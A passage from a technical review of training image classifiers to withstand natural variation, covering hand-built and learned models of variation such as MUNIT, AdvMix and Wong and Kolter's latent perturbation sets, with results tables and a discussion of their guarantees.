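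The threshold of 12 separates the background from the pen strokes. MNIST strokes have soft grey edges, and most of those edge values are above 12, so they stay grey. On a bright red background, this gives the digit a dark outline that a real photograph wouldn't show. This flaw helps preserve the label. If r, g and b are all 255, the white interior of the stroke disappears into the white background, and only the grey outline shows which digit it is. The same setting would erase a digit with sharp edges.

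Robey tested the routine by training on the ordinary grey digits and testing on digits with random background colours. A table in his thesis reports accuracies of 87.8 percent for standard training, 75.9 percent for norm-bounded training and about 98.8 percent for model-based training. A figure caption for the same experiment gives a larger gap, with the first two methods below 70 percent and the model-based ones above 99 percent. Both versions favour the known model, but the test was easy for it because the same routine produced the test images, which guaranteed that the model covered their variation.

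Robey left gradient search out of this experiment, saying that the model isn't differentiable. But the background values in the published routine change in direct proportion to r, g and b, so the gradient with respect to δ exists, and the obstacle was probably in the code.

### Rendering and sensor physics

When a full three-dimensional description of a scene is available, a renderer can act as G. The nuisance parameter can then specify the position of the sun, the viewing angle or the colour of a surface, and the scene file guarantees the label. Robey and colleagues cite earlier work that searched for changes that fool a network by using differentiable renderers, which supply gradients with respect to such settings. Ordinary photographs have no scene description, so this method is mostly limited to simulated data.

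Some weather has a formula too, despite the claim by Robey and colleagues that no analytic model can change the weather in an image. The standard model of haze computes each pixel as

hazy value = clear value × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · distance)

A is the brightness of the haze and β is its density, so two numbers describe uniform haze. If the haze halves the contrast of a sign at 50 metres, it leaves a quarter of the contrast at 100 metres. But the formula also requires the distance to every point in the picture, which a single photograph doesn't record. Falling snow is even harder to model, because it hides parts of the scene and settles on others.

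Some natural variation comes from the sensor itself. Synthetic aperture radar builds images from radio echoes recorded along a flight path. Many echoes interfere within each pixel, producing a grainy pattern called speckle. In the usual model, speckle multiplies the true intensity by a random factor with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1/√L, where L is the number of independent measurements averaged together. The grain is as strong as the signal when L = 1 and a quarter as strong when L = 16. Physics-based augmentation can therefore create realistic training images by varying L. Although L alone sets the strength of the grain, each pixel has its own random factor, so the possible images don't form a low-dimensional surface.

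Physics also rules out some changes to radar images that are harmless in ordinary photographs. A radar shadow always falls on the side facing away from the antenna. Rotating the image by 90 degrees also rotates the shadow, producing an image that the radar would not record in its usual format.

### Building the symmetry into the network

Training against G encourages invariance, f(G(x, δ)) = f(x), meaning the output stays the same when G changes the input. For some known models of variation, designers can build invariance into the network. They often start with equivariance, f(T(x, δ)) = T(f(x), δ), meaning the output changes in step with the input when T transforms the input.

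Convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every position, so when an object shifts, the pattern of responses shifts with it. Averaging the responses over all positions removes the effect of the shift. Group convolutions extend this to other symmetries. For example, a layer can apply each filter in four orientations, so turning the image by 90 degrees only rearranges the responses. Robey and colleagues cite evidence that rotation-equivariant networks are much less vulnerable to geometric attacks.

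A symmetry built into the network requires no search during training and applies to images the network has never seen. But it works only for transformations that can be repeated and undone, such as rotations. It doesn't work for snow, which hides pixels that no inverse operation can recover.

An exact symmetry also can't be limited to a chosen range. If a network gives every image the same label as that image turned by 30 degrees, it must give a 6 and a 9 the same label, because six such turns take one to the other. Training avoids this because it encourages invariance only around the training images, and a 6 that has already been turned by 30 degrees isn't used as a starting point for further turns.

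In practice, ordinary convolutional networks are only approximately invariant to shifts. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, worst-case shifts of up to three pixels, without any rotation, cut the accuracy of the standard CIFAR-10 network from 92.6 to 66.2 percent. Part of the drop occurred because the shifts pushed pixels out of view. When the researchers added a black margin around the images to prevent this, accuracy fell from 91.8 to 83.4 percent. Training on shifted images can therefore help even a network whose design already favours shift invariance.

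### Composing two models

Real conditions often change together, as when a sign is both snow-covered and badly lit. Robey and colleagues combine two models by feeding the output of one into the other:

G(x, δ) = G1(G2(x, δ), δ)

They apply this to pairs such as brightness and contrast, or brightness and snow. The formula published in both the 2020 paper and the thesis uses the same δ for both models, which ties the two variations together. Suppose δ is a single number from −1 to 1, and higher values mean more brightness in G1 and more contrast in G2. The combined model can then make a picture bright with high contrast or dark with low contrast, but not bright with low contrast.

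In learned models, a given number in δ may have unrelated effects in G1 and G2, so the link is more arbitrary than that. But it still removes combinations. Two models with eight numbers each have 16 settings to vary, and a shared δ leaves only eight. Separate parameters remove the restriction:

G(x, δ1, δ2) = G1(G2(x, δ2), δ1)

Other work with known models takes this form. *General Lipschitz* (2023) combines shifts, blur, brightness and contrast and gives each its own range. Engstrom and colleagues had composed a rotation with a shift, varying the two independently, before Robey and colleagues described composability as unique to their framework. Engstrom and colleagues also added norm-bounded changes to the rotated and shifted images, and found that the combined loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

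The order of the models affects the result. Multiplying every pixel value by 0.5 and then adding 0.2 gives a brighter picture than adding 0.2 first, because multiplying second also halves the added 0.2. With learned models, the order also determines each model's input. If G2 adds snow before G1 changes the brightness, and G1 was trained on clear pictures, G1 has to process snowy images unlike any in its training data.

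Composing models of variation can also break the assumption that the label stays the same, even when each model satisfies it alone. Suppose the lettering on a sign differs from its background by 80 brightness levels. Reducing the contrast to a quarter leaves 20 levels, which a person may still be able to read. Adding haze that removes three quarters of the remaining contrast leaves only 5, which may be too few. If each model has its own parameters, the search can reach such extreme pairs, so the combined nuisance space needs its own limits.

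## Learning variation from unpaired images

A car company might have thousands of photographs of traffic signs in sunshine and thousands more in snow, but none that show the same sign from the same spot in both. Such pairs are hard to collect because a photographer has to return months later, and the scene must be otherwise unchanged. Without them, there is no correct snowy version of a given sunny picture to train a network on.

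Robey and colleagues therefore learn the model of natural variation, G, from two separate collections of images, domain A without the variation and domain B with it. The images don't need labels, and those in one domain don't have to correspond to those in the other. For the SVHN house numbers, for example, they put low-contrast photographs in domain A and high-contrast ones in domain B. They learn G before training the classifier.

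### Matching distributions

Let P_A and P_B be the distributions of images in the two domains, and let the nuisance parameter δ come from a simple distribution such as a standard Gaussian. If x is a random image from P_A and δ a random draw, G(x, δ) should be distributed like P_B. Training looks for the weights θ of G that come closest to this:

min over θ of d( P_B, distribution of G_θ(x, δ) )

Here d is a measure of distance between two distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice, a GAN discriminator replaces d. The random δ is necessary because one sunny scene has many snowy versions, and G should be able to produce all of them.

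This goal applies to whole collections of images and puts no condition on any single image. A function that ignored x and turned δ into a random snowy photograph would fully meet it, and the classifier would then train on images unrelated to their labels. Or suppose each domain contains equal numbers of stop signs and yield signs. A G that adds snow and also swaps the two kinds of sign produces exactly the right distribution with every label wrong. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" for this reason and adds further constraints.

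### How MUNIT works

Robey and colleagues use Huang and colleagues' method, MUNIT, for most of their learned models. MUNIT assumes that two codes determine every image. The content code c describes what the two domains have in common, and the style code s describes what is specific to one domain. Huang and colleagues think of content as the spatial structure of a scene and of style as the way it is rendered. A sunny and a snowy picture of the same street would share c and differ in s.

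Each domain has its own four networks:

- a content encoder C, which turns an image into a grid of features;
- a style encoder S, which turns an image into a short list of numbers;
- a decoder Dec, which builds an image from a content code and a style code;
- a discriminator, as in any GAN.

To put snow on a sunny picture, MUNIT extracts the content with domain A's encoder, draws a random style code and passes both to domain B's decoder:

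G(x, δ) = Dec_B( C_A(x), δ )

The nuisance parameter is therefore a style code for domain B. MUNIT also learns the translation from B to A, which Robey and colleagues don't use.

The training loss has four parts, each with a counterpart for the opposite direction:

1. Image reconstruction, ‖Dec_A(C_A(x), S_A(x)) − x‖₁, is small when an image survives being encoded and decoded within its own domain.
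2. Content reconstruction, ‖C_B(Dec_B(c, δ)) − c‖₁, is small when the content code can be recovered from the translated image.
3. Style reconstruction, ‖S_B(Dec_B(c, δ)) − δ‖₁, is small when δ can be recovered from the translated image.
4. The adversarial loss is small when the discriminator can't tell translated images from real ones.

‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Training minimises a weighted sum of the loss terms. According to the review *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021), Huang and colleagues gave image reconstruction a weight of 10 and the two code terms a weight of 1.

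The content term rules out a function that ignores x, because c can't be recovered from an unrelated photograph. The style term likewise rules out a function that ignores δ. Huang and colleagues tested the terms by leaving them out one at a time when turning line drawings of shoes into photographs. They asked people to choose whether each version's output or the full method's was more accurate. They measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between two outputs for the same drawing.

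| Version | Preferred to full MUNIT | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full MUNIT | 50% (by definition) | 0.109 |
| Without image reconstruction | 6.0% | 0.213 |
| Without content reconstruction | 20.7% | 0.172 |
| Without style reconstruction | 28.6% | 0.070 |
| CycleGAN with added noise | 29.5% | 0.016 |
| BicycleGAN, trained on pairs | 56.7% | 0.104 |

CycleGAN, an earlier method for unpaired images, requires that an image translated to the other domain and back come out unchanged. Even with random noise as an extra input, it produced nearly the same shoe every time. It would be of little use as a model of natural variation, since changing δ would barely change the image. Huang and colleagues prove that strict cycle consistency always prevents varied outputs. MUNIT's losses imply a weaker version, in which an image is recovered only if it is translated back with its original style code.

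Huang and colleagues also prove that when the loss reaches its minimum, the style codes of real domain B images follow the standard Gaussian. The eight-dimensional cube that Robey and colleagues search would therefore contain the style codes of only about 5 percent of the real snowy photographs. A possible remedy is to compute δ from real photographs, as S_B(x′), which Huang and colleagues do to copy the style of a particular picture.

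### What holds the content in place

The four losses still allow the swapped signs. Suppose a MUNIT model works perfectly. We can make domain B's decoder exchange "stop" and "yield" in the content code before drawing the image, and make domain B's content encoder exchange them back. The two changes cancel in every reconstruction. If the two signs are equally common and appear in similar scenes, the discriminators receive the same distributions as before. Huang and colleagues prove that any model with perfect reconstructions and matching distributions minimises the total loss, so the altered model has the same total loss as the original.

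In practice, the design of the networks makes such a swap unlikely. The content encoder applies instance normalisation, which subtracts each feature channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A channel with the values 10, 20 and 30 becomes −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Halving the contrast and adding 5 changes the original values to 10, 15 and 20, which normalise to the same three numbers. Normalisation therefore tends to remove overall brightness and contrast from the content code while preserving the arrangement of shapes.

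The style encoder averages its features over all positions, which discards most of the information about where things are. In the decoder, a small network converts the style code into two numbers for each channel, γ and β, and every feature value z becomes

γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. The same γ and β apply everywhere in the picture. It is easy for such a decoder to change the overall look of a scene and hard for it to replace one shape with another. *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (2020) likewise finds no strict constraints on MUNIT's codes and attributes the separation to these design choices and to the content that the domains share.

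The design also limits which kinds of variation MUNIT can learn. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, knew of no work that had trained a MUNIT-like model to rotate images. Snow is an intermediate case because the style code can set how heavy the snow is but has little control over where each patch lies, so the positions have to follow from the image's content.

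Colour is a more serious problem because the decoder can easily change it and it sometimes determines the label. When Zhou and colleagues trained a version of MUNIT on German traffic signs, it varied the colour of objects along with the lighting and the background. This would be harmless for cars, but the colour of a traffic sign is part of its meaning.

MUNIT treats whatever the two domains share as content, so whether content includes the label depends on how someone chose the domains. Huang and colleagues translated pictures of house cats into dogs and big cats, deliberately changing the species while mostly keeping the pose. If the translated images kept their original labels, those labels would all be wrong for a species classifier.

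### Better models, better classifiers

Robey and colleagues used the SVHN contrast task to test how good G has to be. They saved copies of G after 10, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 training steps. With each copy, they trained five classifiers, using the worst of ten random draws of δ, and tested them on real high-contrast images.

Accuracy rose with the number of steps. The 10-step model produced only random noise, and classifiers trained with it did about as well as one with standard training, which scored 55.9 percent on this shift. The 4,000-step model kept the digits readable while changing the contrast. In the main experiment on the same shift, a finished model brought accuracy to 74.3 percent.

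A useless G did reassuringly little damage, probably because the training loss also includes the original images, so the classifier could still learn from those. But the early copies failed in an obvious way, and the experiment didn't measure image quality separately from the number of steps. It also doesn't cover other kinds of failure, such as a model that draws convincing snow on the wrong sign. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model isn't guaranteed to reflect natural conditions.

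### AdvMix: variation from a single collection

MUNIT needs a domain B, so someone has to decide in advance which variation matters and find images of it. AdvMix, the method of Gowal and colleagues, needs only one collection, because the images in it already differ in lighting, colour and so on. AdvMix takes these differences from one image and applies them to another.

AdvMix relies on StyleGAN, a GAN whose generator works in two stages. The first stage turns random noise into a set of latent codes, one for each layer of the second stage, which draws the image from coarse structure to fine detail. For faces, the codes for the coarse layers control things like pose, and those for the fine layers mainly control the colour scheme. Gowal and colleagues assume that only the coarse codes, z∥, can affect the label. The fine codes, z⊥, serve as the nuisance parameter:

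G(x, δ) = dec( z∥(x), δ )

The published software for faces uses 18 codes of 512 numbers each. It keeps the first eight codes and replaces the other ten, so δ has 5,120 numbers, whereas Robey and colleagues use a δ of eight numbers for large images.

StyleGAN has no encoder, so AdvMix has to find the codes of each training image by optimisation, once per image. It starts from the average codes and adjusts them, over 2,000 steps in the published code, to make the decoded picture resemble the original in both its pixels and the features that a trained image classifier extracts from it. Several sets of codes can produce the same picture, and some give poor results once the fine codes change. So at every step, AdvMix also decodes the current coarse codes with random fine codes and penalises results that no longer resemble the original.

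During classifier training, the inner maximisation applies PGD to the fine codes:

1. Draw random noise, pass it through StyleGAN's first stage and keep the fine codes.
2. Combine them with the coarse codes of the training image and take seven PGD steps, moving each fine-code number by 0.005 per step and keeping it within 0.03 of its starting value.
3. Start again from new noise, for five starts in all.

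The classifier trains on the image with the highest loss, using the original label. RandMix, the comparison method, uses one random set of fine codes and no search.

The first tests used coloured MNIST digits. Each digit class had a typical colour in the training set, so a network could learn to classify digits by colour, but colours were random in the test set. AdvMix and RandMix both beat standard training, norm-bounded adversarial training and an augmentation method that blends pairs of images.

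A second test asked what happens when the generator itself has seen little variation. Gowal and colleagues limited the digits to red, green and blue, used a simple linear classifier and trained StyleGAN on collections with more and more red:

| Images used to train StyleGAN | RandMix accuracy | AdvMix accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal colours | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| 99% red | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| 99.9% red | 53.6% | 85.0% |

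The search lowers accuracy by a few points when all colours are equally common, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to unstable training. It helps a great deal when other colours are rare. When 99.9 percent of images are red, five random starts would include another colour for only about 1 image in 200. Either the gradient steps led to the rare colours, or the few found by chance were enough because the search keeps the hardest image it finds. The setting is artificial, and the gap was only about one point with a convolutional network and a milder bias.

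For a more realistic test, they used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for forty attributes. On ordinary test images, AdvMix detected smiles with 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 90.2 percent for standard training and 90.4 percent for RandMix, so it made about a fifth fewer errors than either. On three other attributes, AdvMix was between 1.1 and 2.1 points more accurate than standard training, while RandMix was 1.6 points less accurate on one of them. Norm-bounded training with a budget of 8/255 did worse than standard training on all four attributes.

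The differences are far larger when the test images also go through the search. Smile detection accuracy then falls to 18.6 percent with standard training and to 74.6 percent with AdvMix. That comparison favours AdvMix because it trained on images from the same generator and the same kind of search. The ordinary test images are therefore better evidence of a practical benefit, but the gains on them are modest, and Gowal and colleagues report no repeated runs.

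All of this depends on the fine codes having no effect on the label. Gowal and colleagues say that a representation which cleanly separates the factors that affect the label from those that don't is rarely available, because people don't always know which changes should affect it. The assumption is reasonable for smiles, but it would fail for hair colour or make-up, because the fine codes change those attributes. Readers can't check it for the other three attributes, because the paper omits their names as sensitive.

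### From common classes to rare ones

Many collections have thousands of images of some classes but only a handful of others. Zhou and colleagues, a group that includes Robey, found that a network that has learned to ignore lighting in the common classes mostly doesn't ignore it in the rare ones.

They built test cases from Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They altered every image at random, by rotating it, changing the background intensity or making the strokes thicker or thinner. Then they removed images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had five. They measured invariance with the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output for an image and for an altered version of it:

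E[ KL( P(·|x) ‖ P(·|x′) ) ]

A divergence of zero means that the alteration has no effect on the output. The divergence rose as the classes got smaller, for all three alterations and over 30 orderings of the classes. Showing the rare classes more often during training reduced the divergence but left the same pattern. The pattern also remained when every class had the same number of original characters and differed only in how many altered versions of them the network was trained on. This suggests that the rare classes mainly lack examples of the variation.

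Generative invariance transfer trains a modified MUNIT on the whole dataset. The model learns to translate between images in that dataset, without a second image domain or class labels. Since the input image already shows what the object is, training can focus on variation that applies to every class. The method then replaces up to half of each training batch with translated images, usually only for classes with fewer than a set number of images.

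| Dataset with rare classes | Resampling only | With learned variation |
|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 42.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 17.0% | 17.4% |

These figures are averages in which every class counts equally. With a loss function designed for rare classes, the baselines were higher and the gains on traffic signs shrank to about four points. The large improvement on traffic signs makes sense, because they appear in all kinds of light and weather, and variation seen in one class can be applied to nearly any other. The method brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs with 8,142 classes. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their generative model couldn't keep so many similar classes apart.

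A learned model of variation isn't always the best choice. RandAugment, which applies standard image operations such as rotations and colour changes at random, reached 45.5 percent on the CIFAR-100 task with the ordinary loss, compared with 42.7 percent for the learned variation. With the loss function for rare classes, the learned variation did better, but only by a point.

Robey and colleagues also learned G for ImageNet from different classes than the ones they classified. They used ten classes to learn snow, fog and similar effects and fifty others to train the classifier, and accuracy still improved over standard training. G must therefore have learned something about snow that isn't specific to those ten classes.

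### How translation goes wrong

The most direct evidence that learned variation can change an image's class comes from Zhou and colleagues. When they applied it to all classes instead of only the small ones, accuracy on the rare CIFAR-10 classes rose, but accuracy on the common ones could fall. On CIFAR-100, overall accuracy dropped to 39.8 percent, below the 41.0 percent achieved without learned variation. On traffic signs, the advantage over resampling shrank from about 11 points to two. The translated images were visibly worse than the originals and add little to a class that already has thousands of real examples. Zhou and colleagues also think that the translation sometimes changed the class. The smaller harm on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation, because its ten broad classes are harder to confuse.

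Matching distributions can itself force labels to change. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) describe this problem for patient scans in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. If sick patients are more common in one domain than in the other, a model that matches the distributions has to add or remove signs of disease. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the images in domain A and a fraction *b* of those in domain B show a tumour. After translation from A to B, a fraction *b* of the images must show a tumour, so at least |*a* − *b*| of them must change from sick to healthy or the reverse. If 50 percent of the images in A and 10 percent of those in B show a tumour, at least 40 percent of the translated images must change.

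The same holds for road signs. If the snowy photographs come from mountain roads, where 30 percent of the signs are warnings, and the sunny ones come from a city, where 10 percent are, a translation that matches the two distributions perfectly changes the class of at least a fifth of the signs. MUNIT's reconstruction losses don't prevent this. Huang and colleagues prove that when these losses are minimized, the content codes have the same distribution in both domains. If the content codes determined the class, both domains would therefore have the same class frequencies. When the frequencies differ, some information about the class must be in the style code, which G draws at random.

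Real training never reaches this minimum, so the damage may be much smaller. Robey and colleagues also largely avoid the problem in their ImageNet experiments, where both domains contain the same ten classes in similar proportions. But someone who uses unlabelled photographs, as their method allows, can't easily check the proportions. With labels, one could sample both domains so that each class is equally common.

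Translation models can also invent content. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, warns that they can add structures to a scan that the patient doesn't have. One cause is a biased discriminator. If tumours appear mostly in domain B, they help the discriminator recognise real domain B images, so the generator can lower its loss by adding tumours. Cohen and colleagues advise doctors not to interpret translated scans directly, but that doesn't prevent errors when the scans are used to train a classifier. If a healthy patient's scan gains a tumour in translation and keeps its "healthy" label, the classifier would learn to label the tumour healthy.

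A network can also achieve a low reconstruction loss without preserving the image's visible content. The review describes findings that CycleGAN had learned to hide features of the original image in the translated one, which lets it restore the original even if the visible content has changed. The same could happen in MUNIT, because its content term only requires that its own encoder can recover the content code, not that a person could recognize the content.

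Finally, G learns every difference between the domains, including unintended ones. When Huang and colleagues trained MUNIT on summer and winter street scenes, it learned the season as a whole, producing winter pictures that varied in their snow and summer pictures that varied in their leaves. This hardly matters for reading traffic signs, but a classifier of tree species would lose the leaves, one of its best cues. In his thesis, Robey applies MUNIT to Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Hospitals can differ in staining, scanners and patients at once, and matching distributions can't separate the three.

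Learning unintended variation can even help. Zhou and colleagues found that, on the characters with altered backgrounds, their learned model did better than the exact function that had produced the alterations, at 50.0 percent compared with 44.2. They suggest that the model had also learned natural differences in handwriting. On the characters with thicker or thinner strokes, the exact function did better, at 53.6 percent compared with 49.2.

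The cancer imaging review suggests adding a loss that penalises changes inside an important region of an image, such as a tumour, if someone has marked that region. Marking it requires some of the labelling work that unpaired learning was meant to avoid. The review also found that translation was more stable when trained on matched pairs of images, though even then the model probably invented some of the content.

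## Learning variation from paired images, and certifying against it

Some natural variation can be captured in matched pairs of images. Software can blur a clean photograph, and a fixed camera can record the same room under 25 different lights. Wong and Kolter learn the model of natural variation, G, from such pairs, each consisting of an image x and an altered version x′. Training compares each output with x′, so a network that turned a stop sign into a yield sign would get a high loss. MUNIT can't make this comparison because it learns from unpaired collections.

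### A conditional autoencoder as the model of variation

Wong and Kolter use a conditional VAE made of three networks:

- The encoder takes both x and x′ and returns a Gaussian distribution q(z|x′, x) over latent codes. The code z describes the change from x to x′.
- The prior network takes only x and returns another Gaussian, p(z|x), with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). It predicts which codes are plausible for this image.
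- The decoder g takes x and a code z and returns an altered image.

Training maximises a lower bound on log p(x′|x), the log-probability of the altered image given the original:

E over z from q(z|x′, x) of log p(x′|z, x) − KL( q(z|x′, x) ‖ p(z|x) )

This is the bound for an ordinary VAE with x as an extra input, except that the second term keeps the encoder's codes close to those the prior network predicts from x, instead of to a fixed distribution. The codes should match these predictions because x′ is unavailable when the model later alters a new image, so only the prior network and the decoder are used. In the CIFAR-10 experiments the second term had a weight of 0.01, which favours accurate images over compact codes.

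To get a nuisance parameter δ, they measure codes from the prior network's mean, in units of its standard deviation:

G(x, δ) = g( μ(x) + σ(x) · δ, x )

The nuisance space Δ is the ball of codes δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. The images that these codes produce from x form the perturbation set B(x), and a robust network should give them all the same label. Because Δ is a norm ball, existing attacks and proofs for norm-bounded perturbations need almost no changes to work on the code instead of the pixels.

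Wong and Kolter choose the radius ε by encoding every pair in a validation set and taking the largest distance between the encoder's mean and the prior network's mean. For CIFAR-10 this gave ε = 28. One unusual pair can inflate this maximum, but they prefer a perturbation set that is too large to one that leaves out real perturbations.

### Two tests for a learned perturbation set

A learned set might miss the variation it should represent, so Wong and Kolter propose two tests that anyone can run on held-out pairs. A norm ball needs no such tests because its formula defines it.

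The *necessary subset* test checks whether B(x) contains a close match to the real altered image x′. It computes

min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of d( G(x, δ), x′ )

where d is a distance such as the mean squared error. Gradient search over δ gives an upper bound on this minimum. A set that fails the test is a poor basis for worst-case training, because the search can't reach conditions that occur in the world. But a set containing every possible image would pass with an error of zero.

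The *sufficient likelihood* test is harder to pass by making the set large. It draws δ at random from a Gaussian cut off at radius ε and requires the average probability of x′ to be above a threshold. The test matters most for data augmentation, which trains on random draws. In practice, the paper reports the mean squared error between random draws and x′.

On CIFAR-10 corruptions, the best match had an average error of 0.005 per pixel value, compared with 0.029 for random draws. Random draws should have a higher error than the best match even if the model is perfect, because the model covers twelve kinds of corruption and most draws will look unlike the snowy version of an image.

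Learning such a set may not take many pairs per image. For rotated, rescaled and shifted MNIST digits, training with one altered version of each digit gave a best-match error of 0.10, compared with 0.11 when training kept generating new versions. The CIFAR-10 model was most accurate when x was always the clean image, and Wong and Kolter recommend this wherever a clean image exists.

### What the theorem proves

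Their first theorem connects the training loss to the necessary subset test. It assumes that the decoder's output distribution is Gaussian with mean g(z, x) and variance 1.

1. *From probability to error.* For such a Gaussian, log p(x′|z, x) equals −½‖x′ − g(z, x)‖² minus a constant. A high first term in the training bound therefore means a low average squared error. Call this average M. It is the squared error summed over all pixel values and averaged over the codes that the encoder might draw.
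2. *From the average to one good code.* Take a ball around the encoder's mean that holds a fraction 1 − α of its probability. If every code in the ball had an error above M/(1 − α), those codes alone would push the average above M. At least one code in the ball must therefore have an error of M/(1 − α) or less.
3. *From the encoder to the prior network.* The Kullback–Leibler term limits how far apart the two Gaussians can be and how much wider the encoder's can be. The good code must then also lie within a certain distance of the prior network's mean.

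Measured from the prior network's mean, that distance is at most

B · r + √(K₁ + K₂ + …)

where r is the radius of the ball in step 2, Kᵢ bounds twice the divergence in the i-th number of the code, and B is a constant that approaches 1 as the divergences shrink.

The CIFAR-10 model had an average reconstruction error of 0.00057 per pixel value. With α = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a match with an error of at most 0.00057/0.9, or about 0.00064. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this bound corresponds to a typical difference of about 6 levels out of 255.

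However, the guarantee holds only if the ball is large enough. The code has about 500 numbers, so a ball that holds 90 percent of the probability has a radius of about 23. The average divergence of 69.3 adds at least √138.6, or about 12, to the required radius. The guarantee therefore needs a radius of at least 35, but Wong and Kolter used 28. The best match they measured in this smaller ball had an error nearly nine times the reconstruction error. The theorem explains why lowering the training loss should help, but the measured error of 0.005 is better evidence about the set they used.

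A second theorem gives a similar bound for random draws, multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with the divergences. It is much looser.

Neither theorem prevents B(x) from containing unnatural images. Wong and Kolter illustrate the problem with a function that is zero except for a narrow spike. If the spike is 10 units high and 0.02 wide at the centre of a standard Gaussian, the function's average under that Gaussian is only about 0.04. Similarly, a decoder could produce terrible images for a few codes with almost no effect on the training loss, and a worst-case search looks for such codes.

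This is also hard to measure. In the CIFAR-10 set, the most distant image that gradient search found had an error of 0.17. But a set that includes both snow and blur must contain images far from any one target.

The theorems also apply only to pairs whose loss is known. A new photograph has no x′ to compare with, so confidence in the set depends on how well the model did on held-out pairs and how similar the photograph is to them.

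### Results on CIFAR-10 corruptions

Wong and Kolter trained G on twelve of the fifteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, all at severity 5, leaving out the three kinds of noise. They acknowledge that this isn't the intended use of the dataset, whose rules discourage training on its corruptions. They kept Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation for testing. Training G took 22 hours on one graphics card, and adversarial training of the classifier took another 28.

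Latent adversarial training runs seven steps of PGD on δ within the full ball of radius 28 and trains on the resulting image. The comparisons include AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, and two published networks trained on norm-bounded perturbations. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a 50-step search over δ. The balls at the three test radii contain a quarter, half and three quarters of the codes of real corruptions.

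| Training | Clean | Corrupted | New corruptions | Robust, ε = 2.7 | Robust, ε = 3.9 | Robust, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random draws from G | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Latent adversarial | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
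| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 39.5% | 34.4% | 16.8% |
| Norm-bounded, ℓ2 | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| Norm-bounded, ℓ∞ | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

At the largest radius, latent adversarial training reached 55.6 percent robust accuracy, while training directly on the corrupted images reached 17.8 percent. The test favours the latent method because the attack draws its images from the same learned set the method trained on. Random draws from G account for about two thirds of the gap, and searching for hard settings accounts for the rest.

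The columns for ordinary corrupted images don't have this bias. There the search made almost no difference, scoring 90.3 percent compared with 90.5 percent for random draws. G itself did help. Training on random draws from G beat training directly on the corrupted images by about three points on the corruptions used in training and by almost five on new ones. This may be because G produces mixtures and intermediate strengths of corruption that the original images lack. Wong and Kolter show it moving smoothly from fog through blur to pixelation.

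The low scores of AugMix and the norm-trained networks are weak evidence against those methods, because neither used corrupted images in training. Wong and Kolter call the result unsurprising, and their AugMix network also did worse than the published one. More surprisingly, both norm-trained networks had higher robust accuracy at every radius than the network trained on the corrupted images. Training on fixed examples of each corruption evidently gave little protection against a search of the variations between and around them.

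The three radii also cover different corruptions, because each type tends to lie at its own distance from the centre of the latent space. A ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out snow, frost, fog, elastic distortion and frosted-glass blur. The scores at 2.7 and 3.9 therefore mostly reflect performance on blur and compression, and only the scores at 10.2 can be of much use for judging performance on weather.

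### Results on lighting

The second large experiment used real variation from the Multi-Illumination dataset, which contains about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. No condition counts as the clean one, so Wong and Kolter trained G on random pairs of photos of the same scene. The classifier labeled every pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper. Half of the real lighting changes have codes within a radius of 7.35, and all are within 17.

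| Training | Ordinary test images | Robust, ε = 7.35 | Robust, ε = 8.81 | Robust, ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| On the real photographs in all lights | 45.2% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| On random draws from G | 41.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Latent adversarial | 41.7% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

Latent adversarial training again did best under attack, with 35.4 percent at the full radius compared with 27.1 percent for training on the real photographs. On ordinary test images, training on the real photographs did better, with 45.2 percent compared with 41.7 percent. It also did better than training on random draws from G in every column, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. Each training scene already came with 25 real lighting conditions, so G may have added little except its own errors.

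The attack images at radius 17 also show the risk of a large set. Wong and Kolter note that dark shadows begin to hide objects in these images. Where a shadow hides an object completely, G no longer preserves the label. Some of the advantage at this radius may come from handling images that no lamp in the dataset produced.

### Randomised smoothing in latent space

An attack only shows that one search failed to fool the network. Randomised smoothing can rule out all attacks within a radius, with a small chance of error, by adding noise and taking a vote. Wong and Kolter apply the noise to δ:

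1. Draw many random values of δ from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s.
2. Produce the image G(x, δ) for each one, classify it and count the labels.
3. From the count, compute p, a lower confidence bound on the winning label's share of the votes.
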